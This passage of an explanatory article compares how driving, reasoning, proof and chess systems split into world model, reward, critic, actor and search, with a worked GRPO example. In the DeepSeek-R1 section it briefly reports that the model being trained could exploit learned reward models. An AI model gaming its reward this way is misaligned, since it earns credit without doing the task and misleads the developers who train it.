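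Wayve's driving network is end-to-end, but the company also uses separate parts outside it. Wayve (2026) lists GAIA, a world model that generates driving videos. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that developers can't just add data and hope hallucinations disappear. He wants an architecture that learns end to end and is also "functionally safe".

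It is too early to compare Wayve's safety with Waymo's. Wayve launched rides in London with Uber on 3 September 2026 with a human supervisor in every car, while Waymo's record comes from driving without anyone at the wheel. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that 15 vehicles are authorised and that an operator briefly took control at a junction during a demonstration.

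### DeepSeek-R1: a hand-written reward and no critic

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one trained with far fewer parts than a chess program has. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. The agent therefore needs no world model to predict how an action changes the text, although it may still be hard to tell whether the new text leads towards a correct answer.

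For mathematics, a short program compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming tasks, the reward came from running the code on test cases. Another rule rewarded the correct format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it found that the actor could exploit them in large-scale training. The need to retrain them would also have complicated the process.

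DeepSeek also dropped the critic, which in this kind of training is typically as large as the actor. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the actor write several answers to each question and compares them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A_i is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every A_i is zero and the actor learns nothing from the question.

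Every token in an answer gets the same advantage A_i, so rewarding a correct answer also reinforces any pointless detour in it. A good critic could detect that the detour did not improve the chance of success, but it would have to estimate that chance accurately from unfinished reasoning.

DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when it tried Monte Carlo tree search. The number of possible continuations grows much faster for text than for chess moves, and limiting how far the search could branch risked trapping it among mediocre solutions. The search also needed a critic to guide each step, and DeepSeek found one hard to train. It still expected search with a good critic to help when a model answers questions, but it couldn't make the model improve repeatedly by learning from its own searches, as AlphaZero does.

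Later work shows that a critic can still be useful. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, put a critic back into the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. The model scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, more than ten points above two critic-free methods that started from the same base model. The critic needed special treatment to work well on long answers, which also supports DeepSeek's view that critics are hard to train.

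Developers returned to learned rewards for tasks where no program could check the answer. DeepSeek-R1 used reward models in a later stage of training, for general requests with no single correct answer. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a language model to find flaws in proofs and used its scores as the reward, because a proof in ordinary language has no final number to compare with a known answer. A second check tests whether the reported flaws are real. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, using a large amount of computation per problem.

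### AlphaProof: search with an exact checker

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines learned judgement with a checker that people wrote. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Each action is a tactic, a command that changes what remains to be proved. For instance, to prove a statement for every whole number, the induction tactic replaces the goal with two smaller ones: that the statement holds for zero, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

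Lean computes the exact goals that result from a tactic or rejects the tactic, so it serves as the world model. It also provides the reward, because it accepts a proof only if every step is valid. A single network suggests tactics and estimates how promising a state is, which makes it both actor and critic. A tree search based on AlphaZero's uses these outputs to decide which tactics to try. After induction, the search has to prove both new goals, so it can't follow only the more promising branch.

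AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants of each one and trained on them before trying the original again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. The solutions took days of computation, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

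Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and a mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement, much as a shield can enforce the wrong rule.

Other systems have since taken both routes. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) kept Lean and a proof search, and added a component that reasons in ordinary language to suggest intermediate results. It reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind's entry that year, Gemini Deep Think, reached the same standard without Lean. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and human graders marked them.

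### The parts by system

In the table, "shared" means that a learned part uses the same network as another part or came from the same foundation model. "Not described" means that the company's accounts cited above give no details.

| System | World model | Reward function | Critic (value function) | Actor | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 19 | Hand-written: rules of chess | Hand-written: game result | Separately learned | Absent; hand-written move ordering | Hand-written |
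| Waymo | Shared: predictions of road users; newer simulator built on Genie 3 | Partly shared: feedback from Waymo's Critic | Not described | Shared | Not described |
| Wayve | Separately learned: GAIA, outside the driving network | Not described | Not described | Learned: one network from sensors to actions | Not described |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Absent | Hand-written for maths and code; separately learned for general requests | Absent | Learned: the language model | Absent |
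| AlphaProof | Hand-written: Lean | Hand-written: Lean | Shared with the actor | Shared with the critic | Hand-written |

Waymo's validation layer has no column of its own because it judges the actor's output without replacing any of the five parts.

The clearest pattern is that developers write a part by hand when they can state its rules exactly, as they can for chess, proof checking in Lean and comparing final answers. The board-game world models written as code also follow this pattern. No system in the table has a hand-written critic or a fully hand-written actor, because nobody has found a short rule for identifying a good chess position or a promising proof. For driving, developers can write down some physical limits and traffic laws, and Waymo's separate check relies on these.

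### Competing explanations

Whether a system has an exact checker accounts for much of the variation in the reward column but less of it in the search column. DeepSeek could check final answers exactly but still found tree search unhelpful for training. One possible reason search worked for AlphaProof is that Lean checks every step, so the search can discard an invalid tactic at once. When only the final answer can be checked, a search has to rely on a critic to evaluate every unfinished attempt. This explanation fits both results, but the two systems also differ in their networks, training data and types of action.

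Search can also work without exact rules, as MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC both search with learned world models. Even when exact rules are available, an agent can play well without search. A chess network trained on Stockfish's scores reached a grandmaster-level rating against people without searching during play. Dreamer 4 is another exception to the main pattern, because it learned its world model of Minecraft from video even though the game is a program with exact rules. Its designers wanted it to train without access to the game.

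Computing needs explain some design choices that the presence of a checker doesn't. DeepSeek dropped the critic, which saved the computation a second large network would need. Waymo says its vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so it has a reason to keep a faster component beside them. Stockfish's small network and its search both suit an ordinary processor. As hardware changes, developers may divide these systems differently.

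Data probably did more to make hand-written judgement disappear. A network trained on millions of scored positions replaced Stockfish's formula, and Waymo says that large datasets let its models learn what is relevant without "brittle human priors". But plentiful data doesn't necessarily lead to a single network. Stockfish has hundreds of billions of training positions and still uses a separate search, while Wayve and Waymo both have large amounts of driving data and disagree about whether to add a separate check.

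Convenience seems to decide the design when performance is nearly equal. Stockfish's developers accepted a small measured loss in performance to remove a quarter of their code, and DeepSeek cited the extra work of retraining reward models. Of these choices, only Stockfish's change of critic had a large public test that kept the rest of the system the same. For the cars, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the design reflects better driving and how much reflects what each company had already built.
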